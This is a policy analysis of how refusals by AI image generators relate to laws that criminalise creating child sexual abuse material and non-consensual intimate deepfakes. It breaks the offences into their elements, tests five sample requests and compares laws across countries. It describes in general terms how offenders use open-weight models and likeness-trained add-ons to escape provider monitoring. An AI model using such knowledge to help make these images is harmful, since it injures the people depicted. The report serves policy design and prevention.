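# Designing AI refusals where creating the content is itself a crime

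## What changes when making the image is the crime

A creation offence is a crime that is complete when someone makes a piece of content, even if no one else ever sees it. In the law on synthetic sexual imagery, such offences cover two kinds of picture. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of a child, and in many countries it includes pictures of children who do not exist. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) shows a real, identifiable adult who did not agree to the picture being made or shared. England and Wales has long punished making indecent pictures of children under the Protection of Children Act 1978. The creation offence for intimate images of adults took effect only on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*.

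Companies that offer image generators comply with these laws partly through refusals, in which the model or the software around it declines to produce what the user asked for. If only sharing the image is illegal, a company that fails to refuse a request can still prevent the crime by catching the image before anyone sends it, but if making the image is illegal, generating it may already be a crime.

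### Five acts a law can punish

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists five possible offences: creating content, possessing it, distributing it, creating or providing a tool or service that produces it, and creating or providing materials that teach others to produce it. The paper is by researchers at MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

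Suppose one person writes a guide to adapting an image model for sexual pictures, and a second person builds the adapted model. A third uses it to make a fake nude picture of a colleague, keeps the file, and posts it in a group chat a week later. The first person has provided instructions, the second has provided a tool, and the third has created, possessed and distributed an image. The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 punishes distributing such a picture of an adult but not creating or possessing it, so the third person commits no offence under that Act until they post it. Under English law, they commit an offence as soon as they create it. For CSAM, as Mai and colleagues set out, the law in England and Wales punishes all five acts.

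### How a request becomes a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes how they work. The system breaks the user's prompt into small pieces called tokens, which the model matches to visual concepts it learned from captioned pictures. The model starts from random noise and removes some at each step, shaping what remains towards the meaning of the prompt, until the image is clear.

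Because the model combines concepts, it can produce things that were never in its training data. A model that has learned what children look like from innocent photographs, and what sex looks like from adult pornography, may be able to combine the two. Removing CSAM from the training data is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and developers have not always done it. LAION-5B, a widely used collection of five billion captioned images, contained links to CSAM, and early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on data that included some illegal material.

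Users can also begin with a photograph. A face swap puts one person's face on another's body, and inpainting fills in a chosen part of an existing picture. Nudification uses such software to make a clothed person appear undressed. These techniques start from a real person, so it is clear who is depicted. A picture generated wholly from text may show no real person. Such a picture is not NCII if it appears to show an adult, but it can still be CSAM if it appears to show a child.

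A company can filter the training data, screen the prompt and any uploaded photograph before the model runs, and examine the finished picture before the user receives it. The last two checks depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider sees each request and can stop it. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever downloads it also controls the filters, and the developer cannot see how it is used.

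Open weights also let people customise a model. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that specialises an existing model, for instance in an artist's style or one person's likeness. People train LoRAs on ordinary home computers and share them separately from the model they modify. Most uses are harmless, but one study that Mai and colleagues cite found that public hosting sites held about 35,000 add-ons and model variants that could generate non-consensual images of individuals.

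Offenders who choose their tools tend to pick ones a provider cannot monitor. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds and works to remove child abuse imagery online, saw members of dark-web forums warn each other against cloud services for fear of being traced. The charity's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that some forums banned people who used these services. A refusal on a hosted service probably does little to hinder that group directly. It matters more for people who would use whatever app is most convenient, and many apps do not refuse. Mai and colleagues describe a test of 155 face-swap services in which 70% complied with requests for nude images.

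### From request to removal

The table follows one synthetic image through five steps, first under a law that punishes only distribution and then under one that also punishes creation.

| Step | What happens | Only distribution is a crime | Creation is a crime too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A user enters a prompt or uploads a photograph | No offence yet | No creation offence yet; a refusal prevents it |
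| Generation | The model produces the image | No offence yet | The creation offence is complete |
| Storage | A device or server keeps the file | No offence yet; deletion prevents one | Deletion does not undo the offence |
| Sharing | Someone sends or posts the image | The offence is complete | A second offence |
| Removal | A platform takes the image down | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

Under a distribution offence, seconds or years may pass between generating an image and sharing it. In that time the user can reconsider, the provider can withhold or delete the file, and a social network can block the upload. Even after sharing, fast removal limits how many people see the picture. Much of the existing protection applies at this stage. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid removal request, and in March 2026 the UK government proposed new takedown duties for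 online services, described in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Platforms find further copies with perceptual hashes, compact fingerprints that match visually similar images. A hash list is of little use against a new picture, because someone must first find the picture and add it to the list.

When making an image is a crime, the offence is complete as soon as the image exists. Only checks that act on the request, or on the model's ability to carry it out, come before the offence. A filter that examines the finished image runs too late to prevent the offence, but it is still worth having because it keeps the image from the user and anyone the user might send it to. Some laws also cover earlier conduct. In England and Wales, for example, it is also an offence to ask another person to make such an image.

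A country that punishes possession but not creation can restrict users almost as much as one that punishes both. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the program ordinarily saves each image to their disk, so they possess it as soon as it is created. With a hosted model, the user's possession begins a moment later, when the app delivers the file. An output filter can prevent that possession by blocking the file before delivery, though a copy may remain on the provider's servers.

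Reece-Greenhalgh, a criminal defence solicitor, explains in *Deepfakes and the criminal law* that English courts have read the "making" of an indecent image of a child to include photocopying it, downloading it, and even receiving it unsolicited over social media. When she wrote, the offence covering images of adults was still a bill. She assumed that "creating" would be read more narrowly, as bringing the image into being, but the draft did not define the word.

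### Why legislators moved earlier

Governments gave two main reasons for acting earlier in this sequence. One was that removal always comes late. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a press release about letting approved bodies test AI models, said that images could be removed only after someone had created and shared them. The other reason was volume, though the figures for it should be read with caution.

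The most widely repeated figure is a 26,385% rise in AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation found 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The increase is real and large, but the percentage is calculated from a base of only 13 and mostly reflects realistic video generation becoming widely available between the two counts. Images and videos together totalled 8,029 in 2025, only 14% more than the year before, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Subtracting the videos from each year's total implies that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Those 4,586 were about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images of every kind in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the foundation's data for 2025.

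The number of still images then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the foundation assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2025 figure in the annual data is slightly higher, at 4,586. The 40% increase in the headline compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was nearly three times as high. The comparison also starts from a year in which the number of still images had dropped.

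The trend also depends on whether reports or images are counted. Each "report" to the foundation is a webpage, which may hold a single image or hundreds. Reports of AI-generated material more than doubled, from 199 in January to October 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025, while the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The UK government's headline gave the increase in reports, and the fall in images and videos appeared in a note.

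Children's own reports have also risen, though less steeply than the 2026 image count. Report Remove, a UK service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves off the internet, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about pictures that the children believed to be fakes. There were 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

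These counts don't include images that people make and keep to themselves, because the foundation finds only what people post or trade where its analysts can look. There is even less evidence about images of adults. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that nudification websites receive over 40 million unique visitors a month, which indicates demand but not the number of images or victims.

### Whether private creation harms anyone

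For a long time, English law treated making an image differently depending on whether it showed a child or an adult. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) still singled out child abuse imagery as the category in which society regards generation itself as harmful. The Law Commission, an independent body that advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, considered a "making" offence for images of adults and rejected it. Respondents to its consultation said that making could cause harms similar to other intimate image abuse, but on the evidence it heard, most of the harm arose when somebody shared the picture or threatened to. Its report, *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), therefore recommended punishing only those acts. Parliament followed that advice in 2023, then reversed course in 2025 and made creating the images an offence too.

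The argument for the older position is that if a man makes a fake picture of a neighbour, looks at it and deletes it, she never learns of it and nothing in her life changes, so punishing him comes close to punishing a fantasy. Reece-Greenhalgh also expected a significant share of those caught by the law to be adolescent boys experimenting with software, with no intention to hurt anybody, who may need education more than prison. Arrests in South Korea support her expectation about age. After sexual deepfakes spread through more than 200 schools, universities and military units in 2024, over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. However, those pictures had circulated, and most of the victims were young too.

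Campaigners first responded by appealing to dignity. People who discover sexual fakes of themselves report a violation of their bodily integrity and often liken it to a sexual contact offence. On its own, this argument supports punishing only the cases that come to light. But English law already punishes a person who, for sexual gratification, secretly films someone undressing, even if he shows the film to nobody, and the Law Commission itself wanted to punish the taking of intimate images without any proof of harm. The disagreement is therefore about whether making a fake nude is like filming someone with a hidden camera. Unlike a fake, the hidden camera reveals something true that the victim had kept private. But a convincing fake uses her real face, and nobody who sees it can tell it from a real image.

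The second answer is fear. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images. That survey predates modern image generators and concerns real recordings, many of them in circulation, so it is better evidence about sharing images than about making them privately. In a more relevant 2026 survey by the UK Safer Internet Centre, 60% of young people worried that somebody would use AI to make inappropriate pictures of them.

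The third answer, and to my mind the most practical one, is how little separates making from sharing.

Once the file exists, its maker can send it in a single message, and nobody can recall the copies. Makers increasingly know the people they depict. Mai and colleagues cite research on the message board 4chan in which people who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of nudification targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Someone who makes a fake of a classmate usually has the classmate's friends among his phone contacts. A law that covers only sending the image can't apply until most of the damage is already under way.

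For CSAM, the argument does not depend on a single depicted person. Offenders have trained LoRAs on the recorded abuse of known victims. One of them is a woman whom the Internet Watch Foundation calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties and was first abused when she was three. Each new picture made with one of these LoRAs uses the victim again. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that realistic fakes burden investigators, who must work out whether the child in a picture exists and needs help.

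The evidence that viewing such images leads to physical abuse is weaker. In a 2021 survey of CSAM users on the dark web by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing CSAM. These self-reports cannot show that viewing led them to seek contact, and the survey did not single out synthetic material. The Internet Watch Foundation says there is no evidence for the opposite claim, that synthetic images give offenders a safe outlet.

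Enforcement remains a weak point in the case for a creation offence. The maker may be the only person who sees the image, so Reece-Greenhalgh expected prosecutions mainly where police search a device for some other reason or where a third party gains access to it. Even then, prosecutors must prove that the suspect made the image and did not just receive it. She thought these difficulties explained why many campaigners also want the software regulated. When someone makes such an image alone on a hosted service, the provider is usually the only other party able to stop it.

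## Breaking a creation offence into its elements

A criminal offence consists of elements, and a court can convict only if the prosecution proves every one of them. Someone writing a refusal policy can turn each element into a question about a request, such as whether the person in the picture is real or whether that person agreed. The model can answer only some of these questions from the prompt.

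The example here is section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, added by section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A person commits the offence if they intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of someone who does not consent, and do not reasonably believe that person consents. Such an image looks like a photograph or film of the person but is wholly or partly not one. The person must appear to be an adult and to be in an intimate state.

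### The elements of section 66E

The criminal act is creating an image, and "image" includes any stored data that software could convert into a picture, so a file that nobody has opened counts. The Act excludes changes to a genuine photograph of someone that add neither intimate detail nor another person. Cropping or brightening a real nude photograph is therefore not creation under section 66E, but removing the dress from a holiday photograph is. Mills & Reeve's *What does the law have to say about Grok, digital undressing* (2026), a law firm's commentary, raises the question of whether the user or the company behind a chatbot "creates" the picture.

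The creation must be intentional, but the maker's motive does not matter. An earlier government draft, which Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* reproduces, required the maker to intend to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to act for the purpose of sexual gratification. The enacted offence requires neither, so someone who makes a fake nude as a joke also commits it.

The picture must look like a photograph or film. A cartoon of a naked colleague falls outside the offence, however recognisable she is.

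Section 66E uses the definition of an intimate state in section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The definition covers sexual acts, anything else a reasonable person would consider sexual, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. "Exposed" includes body parts that are visible through wet or transparent clothing, covered only by underwear, or hidden by pixelation or an object that covers no more than underwear would, so a policy that covers only nudity is too narrow. The definition excludes things of a kind ordinarily seen in public, though it still covers breastfeeding. This exception normally applies to a bikini but usually not to underwear of the same size.

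Adulthood depends on appearance. The image qualifies if its predominant impression is of someone aged 18 or over, even if some physical features look younger. If the impression is of a child, the laws on child images apply instead.

Consent means consent to the creation of the image. It can be general or specific, but posting ordinary photographs online does not count as consent to a synthetic nude. Someone who makes an image without consent is not guilty if they reasonably believed they had it. A court decides whether the belief was reasonable by looking at all the circumstances, including any steps the person took to find out. *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images (‘Deepfakes’)*, a guide from the UK online-safety charity SWGfL, explains that thinking someone would be okay with it is not enough.

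A defendant can also avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. The Act gives no examples, and the government must publish a review of the defence by February 2028. Only magistrates' courts can try the offence, and the maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term would rise to 51 weeks if the government brought an older sentencing provision into force. Prosecutors must start proceedings within six months of having enough evidence and within three years of the offence. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 amends some surrounding provisions but not these elements, and its amendments were not in force in mid-2026.

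### Whether a refused request is still an offence

If a model refuses, no image exists and nobody has committed the section 66E offence. Prosecutors cannot charge an attempt either, because the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 does not generally cover offences that only magistrates can try.

Section 66F fills much of that gap by making it an offence to intentionally request a purported intimate image of another person, again without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. The offence is complete whether or not anyone creates the image. Asking for a particular detail in such an image is also an offence, so a follow-up instruction can count separately. Agreeing to an offer can be an offence too. The relevant consent is to the request itself, so a woman who lets her partner edit her photographs at home has not necessarily consented to his sending the request to a website.

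It is unclear whether prompting an image model counts as a request under section 66F. A request must be directed to a particular person or persons, or be available to one or more people, and an image model is not a person in law. On a narrow reading, typing a prompt is like pressing a button in photo-editing software, so a user whose prompt fails has not made a request to anyone. On a broader reading, the user directs the request to the company that runs the service. English statutes ordinarily count companies as persons, and section 66F applies wherever in the world the recipient is.

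Public statements support the broader reading. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told Parliament that people commit an offence if they "create – or seek to create" such content, including on the social network X. Professor Clare McGlynn of Durham University gave Big Issue the example of asking Grok, the chatbot built into X. Mills & Reeve think section 66F would apply to someone who prompts Grok even if section 66E did not, and SWGfL list websites among the possible recipients of an unlawful request.

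None of these statements binds a court, and neither Mills & Reeve nor SWGfL discusses the word "person". A defendant could argue that no human at the company read the prompt. For a hosted model, the broader reading still seems more likely, because Parliament designed the requesting offence to apply even if no image is made, and a company receives the request. That reading is much weaker for a model on the user's own computer, where the prompt goes to nobody else. A refusal by a hosted service therefore prevents the creation offence, but the user may already have committed the requesting offence.

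### Two laws on images of children

Which law applies to an image of a child depends first on whether it looks like a photograph. In *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, tells its lawyers to consider how the image would look if printed. If it would pass as a photograph, they should apply the Protection of Children Act 1978. A drawing, cartoon or obviously computer-generated picture may instead be a "prohibited image" under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009.

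The 1978 Act punishes making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, meaning anyone under 18. The child need not be real. An image counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it gives, which mirrors the test for adults. Consent is not an element. The court judges indecency objectively from the picture and the child's age, whatever the maker's motive. The jury decides age without expert evidence.

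The defences are narrower than for an adult image. Having a legitimate reason, or not knowing what a file contained, can excuse possession or distribution under the 1978 Act, but not making. The defences for making mainly protect people working in criminal justice, the security services and Ofcom, the online-safety regulator. Another defence covers photographs of a child over 16 who consented and is the defendant's spouse or civil partner. Mills & Reeve doubted in January 2026 that the 1978 Act was clear enough to enforce against the Grok images, but under CPS guidance, convincing AI-generated images count as pseudo-photographs.

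The courts read "making" broadly enough to include causing an image to appear on a screen. A user who prompts a hosted model and views the result has therefore probably made a pseudo-photograph, even though the computation happened on someone else's server. If the model refuses, submitting the prompt could still be an attempt to make the image, because the Crown Court can try the 1978 offence and so the law of attempts applies. Liability for an attempt does not depend on the prompt reaching a "person".

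Section 62 makes it an offence to possess certain images of children, including imaginary children. An image is covered only if it is pornographic, is obscene in character, and either focuses on a child's intimate parts or depicts sexual activity.

Section 62 contains no offence of making, so a user does not complete the crime when a company's server generates a prohibited drawing. The user must also have custody or control of the image, be able to access it and know they have it. An output filter on a hosted service can therefore still prevent the user's offence. With a pseudo-photograph, the filter acts too late because making the image is itself an offence.

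A provider cannot rely on that filter for every request for a drawing, because the model may return something photorealistic. Section 62 also excludes tracings and other derivatives of photographs, which the 1978 Act covers, so applying a cartoon effect to an indecent photograph of a child does not bring the result under the possession offence. The new generator offence, also in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 but not in force in August, defines a child abuse image to include both the images covered by section 62 and those covered by the 1978 Act.

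### What a request reveals

The table restates each element as a policy question. "Observable" means the prompt or upload contains the answer, and "inferred" means the system must estimate it.

| Element | Question for the policy | What the request reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or making | Would the answer be a new image, or add something intimate to an old one? | Observable |
| Intention | Is the user trying to get a sexual image? | Observable if explicit, otherwise inferred from the conversation |
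| Photographic appearance | Would the result pass as a photograph? | Inferred from the requested style; observable in the output |
| Intimate state, or indecency for a child | What would the picture show? | Observable if explicit, otherwise inferred |
| Another real person | Does the picture show someone real who is not the user? | Observable for a well-known name; often unknown for a private person |
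| Apparent age | Would a viewer take the person for a child? | Inferred from the request, then from the output |
| True age | How old is the real person? | Unknown |
| Absence of consent | Did the person agree to this image, or to this request? | Unknown |
| No reasonable belief in consent | Does the user have good grounds for thinking so? | Unknown, apart from the user's own account |
| Reasonable excuse | Is there a justification a court would accept? | Unknown |
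| Possession (section 62) | Will the user receive the file? | Not in the request, but a hosted provider controls delivery |

Consent is hard for a provider to verify because the person depicted takes no part in the conversation. If a user writes "she said yes", the claim may be true, and a court might later test it against messages on the user's phone, but a provider that has only the prompt cannot check it.

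An uploaded photograph normally establishes that a real person is involved, but not whether that person is the user. A full name alone doesn't establish that the person is real, because it may belong to a private individual or to a character in a novel.

True age matters less for invented people, who have only an apparent age. A real person can look older or younger than they are. Suppose someone makes a fake nude from a photograph of a 17-year-old who looks 22. The result appears to show an adult, so section 66E can apply, but the 1978 Act may also apply because the person is a child. Software that estimates age from a face would miss that the person is under 18.

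### How close a likeness must be

Section 66E requires that the image appear to be a photograph "of the person", but does not use the word "identifiable". The Act does not specify whether the viewer is a close friend, a stranger or a face-recognition program. Mai and colleagues note that existing guidance does not settle how similar an image must be, which features count, or whether an automated tool has to reach the same answer as a human investigator.

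Wholly generated faces are harder to judge than face swaps and inpainting, which start from a real person. Mai and colleagues discuss research on six synthetic face-recognition systems. In every dataset, software matched synthetic faces to real people in the training data. Human reviewers found that some matches contained no visible face, and they disagreed about whether others looked alike. Another study found that people's judgments of identity differ from computed similarity scores, although its test images came from older techniques. A provider can use a similarity score to decide which requests to examine, but no score marks the legal boundary. Tattoos, skin marks and vein patterns can also identify someone in real photographs, but it is unclear whether they are reliable in synthetic images, which leaves doubt about pictures that hide the face.

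The intention element should exclude some accidental matches. A user who asks for an invented woman and gets an image that happens to resemble a stranger has not intentionally created an image of that stranger. Someone who describes his former girlfriend in detail, or loads a LoRA trained on her face, intends the likeness even if he never types her name.

A civil case in London raises a related question about realism. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok that was formerly called xAI, over sexualised images that users made of her. Her lawyer has framed the dispute as whether a picture designed to look like someone is legally a picture "of" them, according to Gadget Review's *UK Lawmaker Sues Musk’s xAI Over Grok Deepfake Bikini Images*. In its defence, dated 29 October 2026, the company argues that sensible viewers would understand the images it left online to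 be fictitious and implausible, so she has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

Asato's claim concerns privacy and data protection, so it will not decide what section 66E means. A criminal defendant could still argue that an absurd scene does not "appear to be" a photograph. The argument looks weak, because a picture can look exactly like a photograph while showing something nobody believes happened. The wording of section 66E concerns how the image looks, and the CPS applies a similar test to images of children. A caption reading "AI-generated" probably makes no difference either.

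### Five test requests

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a named colleague and asks the model to undress her. This request meets nearly every element of the section 66E offence. The colleague is real, the result will look like a photograph, and the edit adds nudity, though underwear would also be enough. Only her consent is unknown, and nothing in the request suggests she gave it. Without her consent or a reasonable belief in it, generating the image is the creation offence unless the maker has a reasonable excuse, and the request is probably an offence even if the model refuses. If the picture appears to show someone under 18, the 1978 Act applies and consent is irrelevant.

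A photorealistic nude of an invented adult falls outside both adult offences, because there is no other person whose consent could be missing. The provider's main remaining risks are that the figure could look under 18, which would make the image a pseudo-photograph of a child, or that the "invented" person could be someone the user knows. The content can also break other laws. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends pornography law to depictions of strangulation, incest and adults role-playing as children.

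Neither child offence requires a real victim, so the model need not identify anyone when a user requests a sexual drawing of an invented child. A drawing is a prohibited image if it is pornographic, obscene and has the required sexual content, and the user commits the section 62 offence as soon as they knowingly gain control of it. Not every drawing with a sexual theme meets all these conditions, and a model cannot reliably predict whether a jury would find a drawing obscene. If the image would pass as a photograph, the crime is committed when it is made.

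In the swimwear request, the user uploads a photograph of themselves to see how a costume would look. If the user is an adult, neither section 66E nor section 66F applies, because both concern images of another person. The same edit to a friend's photograph would usually be lawful under section 66E too, because people see ordinary swimwear in public. Big Issue described a torrent of Grok pictures of women in bikinis, and this exception for what is seen in public may take the plainest of them outside the offence. A sexual pose or transparent fabric can bring an image back within the offence. For a child's photograph, the question is whether the result is indecent, and ordinary swimwear alone would not normally make it so.

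The last user uploads a selfie, asks for a nude version and states that they consent. If the face is the user's and the user is an adult, the two adult offences do not apply, even without the statement of consent. If the face is someone else's, the statement has no value because only the person depicted can consent. The same words and the same kind of photograph can therefore make up a lawful request or a criminal one. If the user is 16, making the image could breach the 1978 Act despite their consent. The CPS considers it highly unlikely that prosecuting a child for making an indecent image of themselves would be in the public interest, and such a prosecution may not even be legally possible. Its guidance states that this legal protection covers only the child, not anyone else who makes, possesses or distributes the image.

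## Comparing the lines that countries draw

Section 66E makes it a crime to create an intimate image of a real adult without consent, whatever the motive and even if the maker keeps it private. Some other countries do not punish the maker until they share the image, while South Korea also punishes people who only view it. Maximum prison terms for making such an image range from six months to seven years. Most of the penalties below for images of adults come from *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing that compared these offences for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly.

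### Making without sharing

Many jurisdictions punish people who distribute sexual deepfakes of adults, and a smaller but growing number also punish those who make them. Outside England and Wales, the latter include South Korea, the Netherlands, the Australian states of Victoria, New South Wales and South Australia, and the US states of Florida and Texas.

South Korea widened an existing offence written for synthetic media. Article 14-2 of its Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes used to apply only when the maker intended to distribute the material, as a translation on the legal blog thanktolaw shows. According to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*, a 2024 amendment removed the need to prove that intent, so making a fake is now an offence even if the maker never shares it.

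The Netherlands relies on a general offence that does not mention AI. Article 254ba of the Dutch Criminal Code, printed in Staatsblad's *Wet seksuele misdrijven* (2024), punishes anyone who intentionally and unlawfully makes a sexual visual representation of a person. In a note on a case under its predecessor, Article 139h, Goudsmit Samaritter argued that pornographic deepfakes are conceptually the same as other "revenge porn" and rightly fell under that article. The ministers Van Weel and Herbert (2026) confirmed in a written answer to parliament that Article 254ba covers AI-generated nudes made without the consent of the person shown.

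Australian states word their offences differently. New South Wales has one offence for altering a real person's image or audio and another for creating material of a "simulated person" meant to represent someone real. South Australia's offence covers AI-generated depictions, so it may not cover a composite made by hand in a photo editor.

Canada, Ireland, Australian federal law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly criminalise sharing. Their maximum sentences are often higher than those for private creation elsewhere, so a severe penalty does not show that a law covers private creation. Canada allows up to ten years in prison for distributing a sexual deepfake. Australian federal law allows up to six years for transmitting one, or seven if the sender also made it, but does not criminalise making one without transmitting it.

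The European Union's Directive on Violence Against Women and Domestic Violence also concerns sharing. Member states have until June 2027 to make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent or to threaten to do so. The directive sets a minimum, so the Netherlands can go further, while another member state can comply fully without making private creation a crime. A company therefore can't give one answer for the whole EU on whether making such a picture is a crime.

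The table lists only enacted laws. The last column covers the two test requests from the previous section whose results differ between countries: digitally undressing a colleague in a photograph, and drawing a sexual picture of an invented child. The results apply when the colleague did not consent and the user shares nothing.

| Place | Law | Private acts it punishes | Maximum prison term | Test request |
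|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Sexual Offences Act 2003, ss. 66E and 66F (added 2025) | Making, requesting | 6 months | Colleague: crime when made |
| South Korea | Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, art. 14-2 (amended 2024) | Making, possessing, buying, saving, watching | 7 years for making, 3 for the rest | Colleague: crime when made |
| Netherlands | Criminal Code, art. 254ba (2024) | Making, possessing | 1 year | Colleague: crime when made |
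| Victoria | Crimes Act 1958 (amended 2022) | Making | 3 years | Colleague: crime when made |
| New South Wales | Crimes Act 1900 (amended 2025) | Making or altering, including audio | 3 years | Colleague: crime when made |
| South Australia | Summary Offences Act 1953 (amended 2025) | Making with AI | 2 years | Colleague: crime when made |
| Florida | Florida Statutes, s. 836.13 (amended 2025) | Making, soliciting, possessing with intent to promote maliciously | 5 years | Colleague: crime when made |
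| Texas | Penal Code, s. 21.165 (2023, widened 2025) | Making | 1 year | Colleague: crime when made |
| Australia, federal | Criminal Code (amended 2024) | None | 6 years for transmitting, 7 if the sender also made it | Colleague: no crime until sent |
| United States, federal | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | None | 2 years for publishing | Colleague: no crime until published |
| Canada | Criminal Code, s. 162.1 (recently amended) | None | 10 years for distributing | Colleague: no crime until distributed |
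| Ireland | Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020 | None | 7 years for distributing | Colleague: no crime until distributed |
| England and Wales | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, s. 62 | Possessing | 3 years | Drawing: crime once the user knowingly controls it, if obscene and pornographic |
| Netherlands | Criminal Code, art. 252 (2024) | Making, acquiring, possessing, accessing | 6 years | Drawing: depends on how "apparently" is read |
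| South Korea | Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offenses | Making, possessing | Life for making | Drawing: crime if clearly recognisable as a child |
| Germany | Criminal Code, s. 184b | Making or possessing realistic images | 5 years for possessing | Drawing: no possession offence if unrealistic |
| Canada | Criminal Code, s. 163.1 | Making, possessing, accessing, including text and audio | 14 years for making | Drawing: crime, with a narrow private exception |
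| Japan | Child pornography law of 1999 (amended 2014) | Possessing images of real children for sexual purposes | 1 year for possessing | Drawing: no crime under this law |

In Australia and the United States, both federal and state law apply. A user in Melbourne who makes a fake nude and keeps it commits a Victorian deepfake offence but not a federal one. Knowing that a user is in Australia is therefore not enough to tell whether making the image is a crime.

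### Motive and proof

Bailie notes that some of the newer creation offences depend on consent and require no proof of why the offender acted. Under such a law, a user's explanation that the picture is a joke or a private fantasy gives the provider no reason to make it.

Motive matters more in the offences of sharing, threatening and possession than in the offence of creating the image. In Ireland, the offence that carries seven years requires the person sharing the image to intend harm or be reckless about causing it. Texas does not require a hostile motive for production, but its separate offence of threatening to produce or distribute a fake requires an intent to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate. In Florida, possession is an offence only with an intent to promote the image maliciously, so someone who generates a fake and keeps it without that intent has committed the generating offence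 but not the possession offence.

Prosecutors must still prove that the suspect meant to make the image, which Van Weel and Herbert say can be hard. Dutch police receive reports of AI-generated child abuse material through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects reports from online platforms. These reports show that someone generated illegal content but not which prompts they used. Police sometimes cannot establish what the user did, whether the request started from a real person's picture, or whether the user meant to make anything illegal.

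This gap matters more for proving a creation offence than a distribution offence, because a message with an attachment shows who sent what. The provider of a hosted model may have the missing prompt, but if the user ran a model at home, the only record may be on their computer.

### Real people, likenesses and voices

Every adult offence in the table protects a real person, so none of them applies to the request for a photorealistic nude of an invented adult, provided the figure looks adult. The two requests in which an adult user edits their own photograph, to try on swimwear or to appear nude, also have the same result across the table.

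The laws link the image to the person in different ways. Florida law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act require an identifiable person. The offence in New South Wales refers to the person the simulated figure is meant to represent. That wording may help a prosecutor when the likeness is poor but the user named the target in the prompt. Section 66E depends on how the image looks, so a poor likeness gives the defence more to argue about.

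The Korean wording quoted by thanktolaw covers editing, synthesising or processing recordings of someone's face, body or voice. Face swaps and nudification fit easily because they start from a recording. A picture generated from a written description of a neighbour fits less well. If the user adds a LoRA trained on photographs of the neighbour, a court could more readily say that the software synthesised the picture from recordings.

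The two laws could also treat a drawing of an adult differently. Section 66E requires the picture to look like a photograph, but Article 254ba covers a "visual representation" of a sexual nature, which the Dutch code defines to include data that can form one. On a literal reading, an explicit and recognisable drawing of a colleague could qualify, although the ministers' answer addressed only AI-generated nudes. Designers of a refusal policy for Dutch users should not assume that a cartoon style makes the request lawful.

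South Korea's offence extends to voices, and New South Wales covers intimate audio as well as images, so someone who clones a colleague's voice to make a sexual recording may commit a creation offence in either place. Section 66E and Article 254ba cover only visual material. A provider that applies its sexual-content rules to its image model but not to its speech model would miss the audio offences.

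None of the adult creation offences in the table appears to cover a written sexual story about a real person. Other laws, such as those on harassment, may still apply if the author sends it to someone.

### Possession and viewing

South Korea has gone furthest in punishing people other than the maker. Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials* reports that its 2024 amendment created penalties of up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won for possessing, purchasing, storing or viewing sexual fakes. The amendment also raised the maximum sentence for editing and distributing them from five years to seven. The Dutch offence covers possession if the holder knows, or reasonably ought to suspect, that someone made the image unlawfully.

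These rules affect requests that start from an existing fake nude. Suppose a user uploads one that someone else made and asks a model to sharpen it. In South Korea or the Netherlands, the user may already have committed a possession offence before sending the request. A refusal can't undo that, but it can prevent the model from making a clearer copy. A policy that prohibits only adding nudity would allow the request, because the image already contains it.

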